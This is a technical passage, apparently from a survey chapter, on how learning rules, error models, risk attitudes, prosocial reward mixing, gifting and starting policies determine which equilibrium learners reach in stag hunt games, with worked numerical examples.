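With one kind of stag, the two rules have identical basins in a single population, though not for two separate learners. With several kinds of stag, the basins differ. In Golman and Page's example, a safe action always has a payoff of 3, and each of two cooperative actions has a payoff of 1 plus five times the share of the population that takes it. Either cooperative action has a higher payoff than the safe one once its share exceeds 40%.

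Suppose 39% of agents choose the first cooperative action, 30% the second and 31% the safe one, with payoffs of 2.95, 2.5 and 3 respectively. Best-repliers all move to the safe action because it has the highest payoff, and cooperation collapses. Under replicator dynamics, the safe action and the first cooperative action both grow, because their payoffs are above the average of about 2.83. The first cooperative action soon passes 40% and takes over the population.

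Golman and Page prove that when there are at least two cooperative actions, each cooperative equilibrium has a larger basin under cultural learning than under best-reply learning. They attribute this to best-reply learning being greedy, because players switch only to the action with the highest current payoff, and a new attempt at cooperation rarely has the highest payoff.

Cultural learning and best-reply learning can lead to opposite outcomes when the game includes a predatory action that robs agents who choose certain naive forms of cooperation. As the benefit of effective cooperation grows, cultural learning reaches effective cooperation from almost every starting point, however the gains from predation change. Best-reply learning reaches it from almost none if those gains grow faster than the benefit of cooperation.

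Imitation does not always lead to cooperation. If the safe action pays more than three times what a lone cooperator earns, both rules end at the safe action from nearly every starting point as the number of cooperative actions grows. When agents are spread over many kinds of stag, it is hard to gather enough hunters for any one of them.

### Error rates that depend on the state

The counting argument assumes that an agent is as likely to err at all-Stag as at all-Hare. Bergin and Lipman question this because, if errors represent experiments, agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game may experiment less often than agents who could do better.

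They work through a stag hunt with h = 8, g = 0, c = 4 and m = 6, whose threshold is 0.6. With equal error rates, all-Hare is stochastically stable. They then set the error rate to ε where the population is heading for Hare and ε^a where it is heading for Stag. In a large population, any exponent a above 3/2 makes all-Stag stochastically stable instead. Leaving all-Stag still takes fewer errors than leaving all-Hare, but each error is so much rarer that the full sequence is less likely.

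In the running example with 100 agents, the sequences have probabilities of order ε^67 and ε^(34a), so the exponent a must exceed 67/34, about 1.97. If hare hunters err once in a hundred revisions, an exponent of 2 means that stag hunters err once in ten thousand.

Their theorem is much more general. Small, state-dependent error rates can be chosen to bring the long-run distribution arbitrarily close to any long-run distribution that the process without errors allows, including any split of time between all-Stag and all-Hare. Adding errors therefore narrows down the prediction only if one restricts how error rates vary between states.

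Bergin and Lipman's theorem depends on some error rates vanishing faster than others. If stag hunters always err at one tenth of the rate of hare hunters, the ratio stays fixed as both rates shrink, and the original prediction still holds in the limit. Bergin and Lipman accept that someone could defend this restriction, but they see no reason to prefer it without a model of why errors occur. They also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which agents experiment less in states that the population has often visited. States that are common early then become harder to leave, and more than one long-run outcome is again possible.

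### Logit choice

One model of errors makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Under logit choice, an agent who expects u_S from Stag and u_H from Hare picks Stag with probability

e^(u_S/η) / (e^(u_S/η) + e^(u_H/η)),

where η is the noise level. With a lot of noise the agent chooses almost at random, and as η approaches zero it almost always picks the better action. A mistake that costs the agent d has a probability of roughly e^(−d/η). For a sequence of mistakes these probabilities multiply, so the costs add up, and the population leaves the equilibrium with the lower total cost more easily.

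In the running example, Stag earns 3p − 2 more than Hare when a share p of the population hunts the stag. The first agent to leave all-Hare loses 2, and each further mistake loses less, falling to zero at the threshold. The losses from the 67 mistakes total about 68. The first agent to leave all-Stag loses only 1, and the losses from the 34 mistakes total about 17. Hare is again stochastically stable, and the margin is wider: the ratio of total losses is about 4 to 1, while the ratio of error counts is about 2 to 1.

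For large populations, the total payoff loss is N(m − g)²/(2D) for leaving all-Hare and N(h − c)²/(2D) for leaving all-Stag, where D is the sum of the two mismatch losses, m − g and h − c. Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by comparing products of losses, which in symmetric two-by-two games are the squares (m − g)² and (h − c)², so logit choice always favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in these games.

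This is more intuitive if we average Stag's advantage over every possible share p of stag hunters. The advantage is linear in p, so its average equals its value at p = 1/2, which determines which action is risk-dominant.

### Agents that care about risk

All the agents so far rank actions by average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, change how they value a gamble and leave everything else in place. Their agents evaluate a random payoff R by the entropic risk measure,

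(1/β)·log E[e^(βR)],

where E denotes the average. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore makes an agent risk-seeking, a negative β makes it risk-averse, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average.

Suppose half the population hunts the stag. Stag then yields 2 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, while Hare yields 1 for certain. An agent with β = 1 values Stag at about 1.36 and chooses it, while an agent with β = −1 values Stag at about −0.36 and chooses Hare.

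Setting the two values equal gives a new Stag threshold. With the payoff letters used for the stag hunt above, it is

p*(β) = (e^(βm) − e^(βg)) / ((e^(βh) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βm) − e^(βg))).

This is the old formula with each payoff x replaced by e^(βx), and it approaches the old threshold as β goes to zero. For the running example with 100 agents, it gives:

| β | Stag threshold | Errors to leave all-Hare | Errors to leave all-Stag | Stochastically stable |
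|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.91 | 91 | 10 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.67 | 67 | 34 | Hare |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | both |
| 1 | 0.33 | 34 | 67 | Stag |

The error counts apply to best response with mutations, Mohammadi and colleagues' term for a model in which every mistake is equally likely. They prove that when one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other action has the better worst case, there is a single cutoff for β. Large populations select the payoff-dominant equilibrium above the cutoff and the one with the better worst case below it. Every generalized stag hunt meets this condition, since a lone stag hunter earns less than any hare hunter. Even when Stag is risk-dominant, a population that is fearful enough ends up hunting hares. With g = 0.5, this happens when β is below about −0.96.

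Logit choice also has a single cutoff, but it can differ from the cutoff for equally likely mistakes. In the running example, the logit cutoff is about 0.72 and the other is 0.48, so a population with β = 0.6 would select Stag under one model of errors and Hare under the other. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. If all payoffs were ten times as large, the cutoffs would be a tenth as large.

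Their theorems hold as the noise vanishes and for populations above some minimum size, which can grow without limit as β approaches the cutoff. All agents in a population share the same β. For games with more than two actions, they analyse only the case where all mistakes are equally likely. They prove that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is then selected if β exceeds log 2 divided by the gap between its payoff and the most any other action could earn. In the running example the gap is 1, so this general bound is 0.69, which is stricter than necessary.

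Mohammadi and colleagues also give formulas for two populations with different attitudes to risk that play against each other. Suppose 100 risk-seeking agents (β = 1) play the running example against 100 cautious ones (β = −1). By these formulas, if 10 of the risk-seekers mistakenly hunt hares, the cautious group abandons Stag and the risk-seekers then follow. The populations leave all-Hare only if at least 34 of the cautious agents mistakenly hunt the stag. Hare is therefore stochastically stable, even though the two attitudes are equally strong. For logit choice between two populations, Mohammadi and colleagues prove a result only for games in which one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, which excludes every generalized stag hunt.

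Changing β moves the basins as well as the long-run prediction. If β = 1, a population that starts with half its members hunting the stag goes straight to all-Stag, without needing rare errors. These agents sometimes take bad bets. When 40% of the population hunts the stag, Stag earns 0.2 on average and Hare earns 1, yet agents with β = 1 choose Stag. The gamble succeeds only because everyone else makes it too. The same question arises for trained agents whose learning rule includes a risk attitude.

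### Rules designed to find the efficient outcome

Engineers who control a group of machines can choose the learning rule. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young, 2012) and *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao, 2014) present rules whose stochastically stable outcomes have the highest total payoff. Each agent needs information only about its own actions and rewards.

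*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the rule of Marden and his coauthors, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each agent has a mood, either content or discontent.

- A discontent agent picks an action at random.
- A content agent repeats its last action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another one. The constant c must be at least the number of agents.
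- A content agent stays content if nothing has changed. Otherwise an agent with reward r becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), and discontent if it does not.

This favours Stag, as van Damme's game from the first section (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2) shows when its payoffs are divided by 4. Two discontent agents who both try Stag earn 1 each, so they become content for certain. If they both try Hare, they earn 1/2 each, and both become content with probability ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/2) = ε. The two equilibria are about equally easy to leave, because either takes one experiment, after which the disturbance usually makes both agents discontent. But Stag is much easier to settle into, so in the long run the agents are more likely to both play Stag than to both play Hare, by a factor of order 1/ε.

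The outcome with the highest total reward need not be an equilibrium. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, the rule that selects this outcome would select mutual cooperation, even though each agent could gain by defecting. Pradelski and Young's rule instead selects the best pure Nash equilibrium, if the game has one. In a stag hunt, both rules are meant to select both agents playing Stag, which is an equilibrium and has the highest total reward.

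Both guarantees require interdependence, meaning that no group of agents can be cut off from the influence of the rest. The running example violates this condition because Hare yields 1 whatever the partner does. A content hare hunter who sees only its own reward cannot tell that its partner has started to experiment, so the disturbance does not spread and neither guarantee applies. Van Damme's game meets the condition because a hare hunter's payoff changes from 2 to 3 when the partner switches to Stag.

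Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to Markov games, in which agents move through a series of states and their actions affect which state comes next. One component, the critic, estimates the total future reward of each combination of actions in each state. The other, the actor, applies the chosen rule to these estimates as if they were the payoffs of a one-shot game, separately for every state and stage. Zhang and colleagues prove that what the rule selects in one-shot games carries over to the stochastically stable policies. The proof covers games with a fixed number of stages. It assumes that the rule can eventually reach every state of the learning process, and that the probability of each step shrinks like a fixed power of ε.

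The method selects the same equilibrium as the rule, even when that equilibrium is bad. One of the rules they consider is log-linear learning, which is logit choice with one agent revising at a time. It maximizes the game's potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone switches action. In the running example, the potential can be set to 1 when both play Stag, 2 when both play Hare, and 0 for a mismatch, so log-linear learning selects Hare. If both agents received the average of their rewards, the potential would be that average, and the same rule would select Stag.

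The efficient rules are also slow. With two agents, each content agent experiments with a probability of at most ε². At ε = 0.1 that is at most once in 100 rounds, but the odds in favour of Stag in van Damme's game are then only of order 10 to 1. Odds of order 1,000 to 1 require ε = 0.001, and each content agent then experiments at most once in a million rounds. With ten agents the exponent is at least 10, so even at ε = 0.1 a content agent experiments no more than once in ten billion rounds. Learning takes even longer in a Markov game, because the estimated payoffs at each stage depend on how the agents behave at later stages and keep shifting until that behaviour settles.

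## Mixing the partner's reward into training

To reach the efficient outcome, engineers can change the reward and keep an ordinary learning rule rather than design a special one. If each agent receives part of its partner's reward during training, an agent that hunts hares also bears some of the harm it does to a lone stag hunter.

### How the mix moves the Stag threshold

Peysakhovich and Lerer train the first agent on the mixed reward

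(1 − α)·R₁ + α·R₂,

where R₁ is its own reward and R₂ is its partner's. The prosociality weight α is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that weighs both rewards equally. An agent with α = 1 is selfless and cares only about its partner's reward.

When both players choose the same action, they earn the same, so mixing leaves h and m alone. Only the mismatches change. The payoff of a lone stag hunter rises from g to g + α(c − g), and the payoff of the hare hunter falls from c to c − α(c − g). Playing Stag by mistake therefore costs α(c − g) less than before, and playing Hare by mistake costs α(c − g) more. The sum of the two losses is still D, so the Stag threshold falls in a straight line:

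p*(α) = p* − α(c − g)/D.

In the running example, c − g is 2 and D is 3. A weight of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3, which is also the turning point of the shared-policy objective. If c = g, a mismatch is equally bad for both players, and changing the weight does not move the threshold.

The two learners can have different weights. With exact gradients, p then changes at the rate D(q − p₁*) and q at the rate D(p − p₂*), where p₁* and p₂* are the two players' own thresholds. Adding the rates, as before, shows that the learners reach Stag if p + q starts above p₁* + p₂*. The shares below are worked arithmetic for the running example, not experimental results:

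| First agent's α | Second agent's α | Thresholds | Starting points that lead to Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 78% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 2/3 | 78% |

Only the sum of the two weights matters here, so two mildly prosocial agents do as well as a selfish agent paired with one that weighs both rewards equally. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about what that agent earns still benefits from making it prosocial. Doing so raises the agent's average final reward from 1.22 to 1.5 (second row), because the pair ends at Stag more often.

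By Theorem 1 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper, Stag's basin in any generalized stag hunt grows with either player's weight, and a large enough weight for one player alone makes Stag the only outcome. Setting the threshold to zero gives the cutoff weight, (m − g)/(c − g), which is 2/3 in van Damme's game (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2). An agent with a larger weight prefers Stag even when it is certain that its partner will hunt hares, because it puts so much value on the partner earning 3 instead of 2. The partner then faces a committed stag hunter and learns to hunt stag too.

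In the running example the required weight is 1, and the guarantee depends on the learning rule. A partner who hunts hares earns 1 whatever anyone else does, so a selfless agent is indifferent once the partner is certain to choose Hare. An agent that best-replies to its beliefs will still play Stag as long as it thinks there is any chance the partner will too. Under gradient ascent, the push towards Stag is proportional to that chance, and it can vanish before the agent plays Stag often enough to make Stag the partner's better choice. This happens from the remaining 22% of starting points in the last row of the table.

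A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric games with more actions, provided that every pair of actions forms a generalized stag hunt and that the only pure equilibria are those in which both players choose the same action.

Setting α close to 1 is risky because real environments rarely have the structure of a stag hunt throughout. An agent with α = 0.9 will give up 8 points to get its partner 1 point, because 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 1 is slightly above zero. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that such an agent will harm itself pointlessly wherever the stag hunt conditions fail. They mostly consider weights of 0.5 or below, because an agent in that range accepts a loss only if its partner gains more.

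### Policy-gradient learners in the matrix game

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the idea on a two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging. They varied the penalty for hunting alone and the agents' prosociality. The agents learned by policy gradient and chose a random action 5% of the time throughout. An early version of the paper says that each pair trained for 2,000 rounds, and it reports behaviour in the last 100 rounds, averaged over 100 pairs.

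Selfish pairs did badly at high penalties, and giving both agents prosocial rewards made them reach Stag more often. In a second set of runs, one agent (the Learner) was always selfish, while the weight that the other (the Teacher) put on its partner's reward varied. Pairs with a prosocial Teacher did better than two selfish agents. The threshold formula predicts the direction of these effects, which hold even though the agents sampled their rewards instead of following an exact gradient.

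The Teacher has an advantage only if its partner learns. Suppose the partner in the running example plays Stag half the time and never adapts. A selfish agent hunts hares and earns 1. A Teacher with α = 0.5 has a threshold of 1/3, so it hunts the stag and earns 0.5 on average. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that playing selfishly is better against a partner that is not adaptive enough.

A more serious danger is that the designer has misjudged the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with h = 2, g = −1, c = 3 and m = 0, an agent that weights both rewards equally values mutual cooperation at 2, a mismatch at 1 in either role and mutual defection at 0, so it cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect and earns 3 a round, while the prosocial agent loses 1. Two selfish agents would each earn 0, so the prosocial agent raises the pair's total reward but leaves its owner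 worse off. If both agents use equal weights, they cooperate and each earns 2, so exploitation is mainly a problem for someone who controls only one of the agents.

### Networks and the weakest-link game

Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested groups of five agents, with 100 runs for each condition. In the network games, every link between two agents is a stag hunt. In a star network, one central agent is linked to the other four, who are not linked to each other. In a complete network, every agent is linked to all the others.

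When an agent has several partners, the designer has to decide how to combine their rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed the average of the other agents' rewards into each agent's own, because an agent in a large group would ignore its own reward if the others' rewards were summed.

Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that a star network reached Stag. In the complete network, one prosocial agent had little effect on which equilibrium the group reached. A calculation with the running example's payoffs shows why, assuming each agent's reward is its average over the games it plays.

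In a star network, the outer agents respond only to the centre, so they all follow if it settles on Stag. In the complete network, a prosocial agent is only one of each neighbour's four partners. Even if that agent always chooses Stag, a selfish neighbour will do the same only if the other three choose Stag with an average probability above 5/9, which is not much below the original 2/3.

The mixed reward also has less effect in a complete network than in a star. The centre of a star determines the whole reward of each outer agent, so equal weights lower the centre's threshold to 1/3, as in the two-player game. An agent in the complete network affects only a quarter of each neighbour's reward, so equal weights lower its threshold only to 0.53. If all five agents start with a probability of one half of playing Stag, even the prosocial agent first moves towards Hare.

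In the weakest-link game, each player chooses how much effort to make. Effort lowers the player's own payoff, and the group's output depends on the lowest effort anyone chose. Even with all five agents prosocial and a high payoff multiplier, the learners coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. Groups of people often fail to coordinate on it too.

A version with two effort levels shows how little the mixed reward can do. Suppose high effort lowers a player's own reward by 1, and each player receives k if all five choose it. Everyone is then better off if all choose high effort whenever k exceeds 1. If every player starts by choosing high effort with probability one half, the chance that the other four all choose it is 1/16, so a selfish player gains from high effort only if k is above 16. For a player with α = 0.5, high effort raises its own reward by k/16 − 1 on average and the average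 reward of the others by k/16. Its mixed reward is half of each, so it rises by k/16 − 1/2, and the player gains from high effort only if k is above 8.

Mixing halves the agent's perceived cost but doesn't change its perceived benefit, because all players share the same output. This is enough for two players who start at one half, but not for five. Mixing in the sum of the others' rewards would lower the requirement to 3.2, but agents would put less weight on their own reward as the group grew.

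### Grid worlds and Pong

In a matrix game, Stag is a single action. Peysakhovich and Lerer also built games in which hunting the stag takes a sequence of moves that the agents have to discover. Three of these games take place on a 5 × 5 grid, where two agents move one square at a time and a convolutional neural network chooses their moves from the image of the board.

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** The grid contains a stag and two plants. A plant is worth 1 point to whoever steps on it. An agent that steps on the stag alone loses points, but if both step on it at once, each gains 5. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
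- **Harvest.** Plants start young and mature later. Picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, while picking a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. An agent that waits risks seeing its partner take the plant early.
- **Escalation.** The agents earn 1 point each whenever they step together onto a marked square, and the next square then lights up. If one of them breaks the streak, the game ends and the other pays a penalty proportional to its length.

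The agents trained for 200,000 episodes in the first two games and 500,000 in Escalation. Peysakhovich and Lerer also adapted the Atari game Pong to resemble Escalation. Both players earn 1 point for every hit, and when one misses the ball, the other loses points, with a larger loss after a longer rally.

All four games broadly followed the matrix game, with greater risk leading to less coordination and prosocial rewards helping the agents reach the better outcomes. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can settle on a streak of any length. Payoffs changed more abruptly in Markov Stag Hunt, where the main choice is whether to always or never hunt, and in Harvest, where it is whether to always or never wait.

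Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents experience while they still act at random. In Harvest, a random policy often picks a mature plant, especially if plants mature early. Once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so that agent is likely to step on it while the other is elsewhere. The agent then loses points and its partner gains nothing, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. When both are prosocial, the second agent has a reason to join the hunt, because joining spares its partner the penalty. In a variant where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt, because they were unlikely to step on it at the same moment by chance. A lower threshold doesn't help agents that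 never experience a successful hunt.

In larger environments, an agent's actions may also have little effect on its partner's reward, in which case mixing that reward in mostly adds noise. Suppose the partner's reward is independent of the agent's action and just as noisy as the agent's own. With α = 0.5, the effect of an action on the training reward halves, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 71% of its original value, so the agent needs about twice as many rounds to detect the effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer give this as a reason why prosocial agents may learn more slowly.

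### Gifts that agents learn to give

A fixed weight requires someone with the authority to change an agent's reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, tried to avoid this requirement. Building on earlier work by Lupu and Precup, they let agents give away some of their own reward as an action. An agent in a stag hunt can then choose Stag, Hare, Stag with a gift or Hare with a gift. The other agent receives the full gift, so the total reward doesn't change.

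A gift reduces the giver's reward by the same amount whatever the partner does. In a one-shot game, giving is therefore always worse than taking the same action without a gift, and Wang and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium includes gifts. The original game's pure equilibria survive and no new ones appear, so gifts can only influence which existing equilibrium the agents reach. Fixed mixing, by contrast, can change the equilibria. A large enough weight on the partner's reward removes the Hare equilibrium in a stag hunt, or makes cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma.

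Gifts can have a lasting effect even though agents eventually stop giving them. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts the stag or hares, so the difference in payoff between its two options stays the same, and so does its Stag threshold. Wang and colleagues' description of gifts as reducing the partner's risk is therefore an incomplete explanation of the effect.

Their learning equations suggest another route. Under a softmax policy, an action's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the agent's average reward. In their medium-risk game, a lone stag hunter loses 6 and a gift is worth 10. If the partner hunts the stag half the time, Stag earns −2 on average and Hare earns 1.

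An agent that plays Stag 70% of the time and cannot give gifts will lower its score for Stag and raise its score for Hare. If it can give gifts, and plays Stag 35% of the time, Hare 15%, and each action with a gift 25%, its average reward is −5.8 before counting any gifts it receives, mostly because of the gifts it gives. Stag without a gift beats this average by 3.8 and Hare without a gift by 6.8. Multiplying these advantages by the actions' probabilities gives 1.33 and 1.02, so the score for Stag rises faster even though Stag earns 3 less. While the agent is learning to stop giving, it strengthens whichever gift-free action it already prefers. Agents that start out inclined towards Stag may then play it often enough for it to become the better reply.

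Wang and colleagues calculated the basins for many starting policies and found that gifts always enlarged Stag's basin, and that larger gifts enlarged it more. They then trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. They ran each game 1,024 times from random starting points, with gifts worth 10. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs, and the last two columns show their results.

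| Game | Stag threshold | Threshold if both had α = 0.5 | Reached Stag without gifts | Reached Stag with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance (any mismatch pays 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Low risk (g = −2) | 3/4 | 3/8 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (g = −6) | 7/8 | 7/16 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (g = −10) | 11/12 | 11/24 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous. At low risk, they seemed to do slight harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of actions to explore, but the difference is less than two standard errors and could be chance. In complete networks at medium risk, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

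Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended at Hare in the three stag hunts. Equal mixing halves the threshold in all three games because c = m, so the threshold stays below one half however severe the penalty. Independent learners that follow exact gradients would then reach Stag from 72%, 62% and 58% of starting points in the three games, in order of increasing risk. Comparing exact gradients with Q-networks is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that fixed mixing is much more effective than gifts for a designer who can use it. Mixing has no effect on the threshold in Assurance, because c = g there.

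The evidence on repeated games is mixed. When the same two agents played ten rounds at medium risk and could see each other's last action, gifts raised the share of runs that reached Stag from 0% to 19.7%. Repetition also allows new equilibria, because an agent can make its behaviour depend on receiving a gift.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for quantum reinforcement learners in an iterated stag hunt. With most of the methods it compares, agents learned to hunt after seeing the partner cooperate. With zero-sum gifting they did not, and with gifts drawn from a separate budget they succeeded only partly. The agents eventually stopped gifting, as theory predicts for the one-shot game, but in the zero-sum version they stopped before learning to hunt.

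Agents can also exchange reward without learning when to give it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) presents DRIVE, a method that builds reciprocal exchanges between pairs of agents into the reward. DRIVE doesn't need a weight shared by the whole population. It also needs no extra actions, so it avoids the exploration problem that Wang and colleagues suspected at low risk.

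### How much prosociality is enough

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents sign a contract to exchange part of their future rewards, and each keeps a share s of its own. With two agents, this is fixed mixing with α = 1 − s. With n agents, s = 1/n gives everyone the same team reward. The paper defines a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate.

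In a stag hunt, whether an agent prefers to cooperate depends on its partner, so the weight on the partner's reward needed for cooperation depends on the criterion used. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest weight that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. This is zero for every stag hunt, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. But with zero weight, independent learners in the running example fail to reach Stag from 78% of starting points. A policy that starts with a one-half probability of Stag and plays itself needs a weight above 0.25 to reach Stag, because only then is the threshold below one half. Making Stag at least as good as Hare against every possible partner takes a weight of 1. Knowing only that the good equilibrium exists is therefore of little use for predicting where learners end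 up.

Xu and his coauthors also replace each reward by its logarithm before mixing, to discourage very unequal outcomes. This makes agents more cautious. If we add 2 to every payoff in the running example so that the logarithms exist, the threshold for a selfish agent rises from 0.67 to 0.79. Equal weights lower it to 0.40, compared with 0.33 without the logarithms.

A stag hunt in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) can be used to check the weight in Theorem 1. Its payoffs are h = 1, g = −0.6, c = 0.9 and m = 0. The model adds a multiple of the partner's reward to the agent's own. Full cooperation and full defection are both stable at a multiple of 0.2, but full defection is no longer stable at 0.8. These multiples correspond to α of about 0.17 and 0.44. The formula (m − g)/(c − g) gives a value between them, α = 0.4, as the point where full defection stops being stable.

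Prosociality could also arise without a designer. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models a population whose members differ in altruism and play an equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted for that altruism. In its stag hunt, the more altruistic agents always cooperate. The others cooperate with them but randomize when paired with each other, so they sometimes miss the best payoff. Evolution therefore leads to a population of only cooperators. This result relies on agents adjusting to their partner's type, which independent learners cannot do at the start of training.

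Training on a shared reward does not necessarily make agents hunt the stag in games outside their training. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained language-model agents to work together in organisations of up to nine. The agents shared one policy, and the training rule credited each of them with the organisation's collective result. When the researchers tested saved versions of the model on a stag hunt, the share choosing Stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the average number of coordinated rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of 3.

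Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the collective reward may not have caused the decline. The threshold formula covers only the game whose rewards the designer mixes, and in these tests the agents had to carry over what they had learned from other tasks. A reward that favoured cooperation in those tasks evidently did not keep them cooperating in the stag hunt.

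## Simulations that vary starting policy, exploration and step size

The starting policy, exploration rate and step size can each determine which equilibrium agents reach in a stag hunt, even when the type of learner and the rewards are the same, but programmers usually choose these settings for speed or stability.

### Where training starts

A neural network usually starts with small random weights, so its output scores are close to zero and the softmax gives every action nearly the same probability. In a stag hunt, almost every training run therefore begins with both agents playing Stag about half the time, whatever the random seed. Independent learners reach Stag only if their starting probabilities average more than p*, so in the running example nearly all of these runs end at Hare.

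The outcome changes if the starting policies are more varied. The table below compares pairs that all start near one half with pairs whose starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the basin formulas for exact gradients.

| Stag threshold p* | Reach Stag, all starts near 1/2 | Reach Stag, starts spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 77.8% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 59.5% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 40.5% |
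| 2/3 | 0% | 22.2% |
| 5/6 | 0% | 5.6% |

Cooperation collapses as p* passes one half if every pair starts near one half, but declines gradually if the starting policies are evenly spread. A success rate therefore means little unless we know both p* and the starting distribution. At p* = 0.55, for example, researchers could raise the success rate from 0% to 40% just by spreading out the starting policies, and mistakenly credit the gain to a new learning rule.

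At p* = 1/2 the outcome is even harder to interpret, because risk dominance favours neither action. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used such a game in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, with h = 3, g = 0, c = 2 and m = 1. Two ordinary Q-learners, which choose by estimated values as Q-networks do, settled on Hare when they had no memory, but each played Stag about half the time when they could remember the last two rounds.

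The agents' estimated values for the two actions were equal, and the program makes an agent randomize whenever the values differ by less than 0.1. The rate of one half therefore isn't evidence that they learned the mixed equilibrium, which is also one half in this game. In the same game, learners that kept track of their partner's behaviour and judged outcomes as gains or losses mostly reached Stag.

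### Good actions that look bad against a random partner

Starting from random play is an old problem in multi-agent learning. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied Q-learners in games where all players receive the same reward. They compared agents that ignore the other players with agents that learn the values of joint actions, and examined how the game and the exploration method affect whether learners reach the best equilibrium. They also proposed optimistic exploration methods.

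Researchers still use two of their games as tests, and *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives the payoffs of both. In the climbing game, the best pair of actions yields 11, but an agent that plays its part of the pair gets −30 or 0 if its partner chooses a different action. Against a partner who picks each of the three actions equally often, this action averages −6.3, the second −7.7 and the safest 3.7. Both agents therefore learn to prefer the safest action, which yields only 5 when both choose it.

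In the penalty game, two pairs of actions yield 10, and agents that aim for different pairs incur a penalty. A third action is safe, yielding 2 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. The safe action has the highest expected payoff against a partner that plays at random whenever the penalty exceeds 8. The benchmark used penalties of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so in four of its five versions a learner that starts from random play initially moves towards the safe action.

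*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a similar game, in which matching on the first action yields 10, on the second 6 and on the third 4. A mismatch between the first two actions gives both agents −20, and any other mismatch yields 0. Against a random partner, the three actions yield −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average. Independent learners end up with 4, while a central controller that chooses both actions gets 10 immediately.

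Reward mixing cannot help here, since the agents' rewards are already identical. The shared-policy objective also fails. With two actions, it always moves a policy that starts by choosing each action half the time towards the better equilibrium, but with three actions it may not. In this last game, a policy that starts by choosing each action a third of the time moves towards the third action, because the first two earn much less on average when the other copy chooses at random.

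A centralized critic, which is given both agents' actions during training and estimates the value of each combination, isn't enough to solve the problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show why. Each agent still chooses only its own action, and its update averages the critic's estimates over the partner's current behaviour. The expected policy gradient is therefore the same as with a separate critic for each agent, and it still favours the safest action.

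### Exploration at a fixed rate

Exploration can make a partner look unreliable even after it has learned to prefer Stag. Suppose an agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it prefers. If it prefers Stag, half of its random picks are Stag too, so it plays Stag with probability 1 − ε/2. Stag is its partner's best reply only if this probability exceeds p*, which means

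ε < 2(1 − p*).

The limit is 2/3 in the running example and 1/3 in the version with g = −4, where p* is 5/6. An agent that prefers Hare plays Stag with probability ε/2, which is at most one half, so Hare remains the best reply at any exploration rate if it is risk-dominant.

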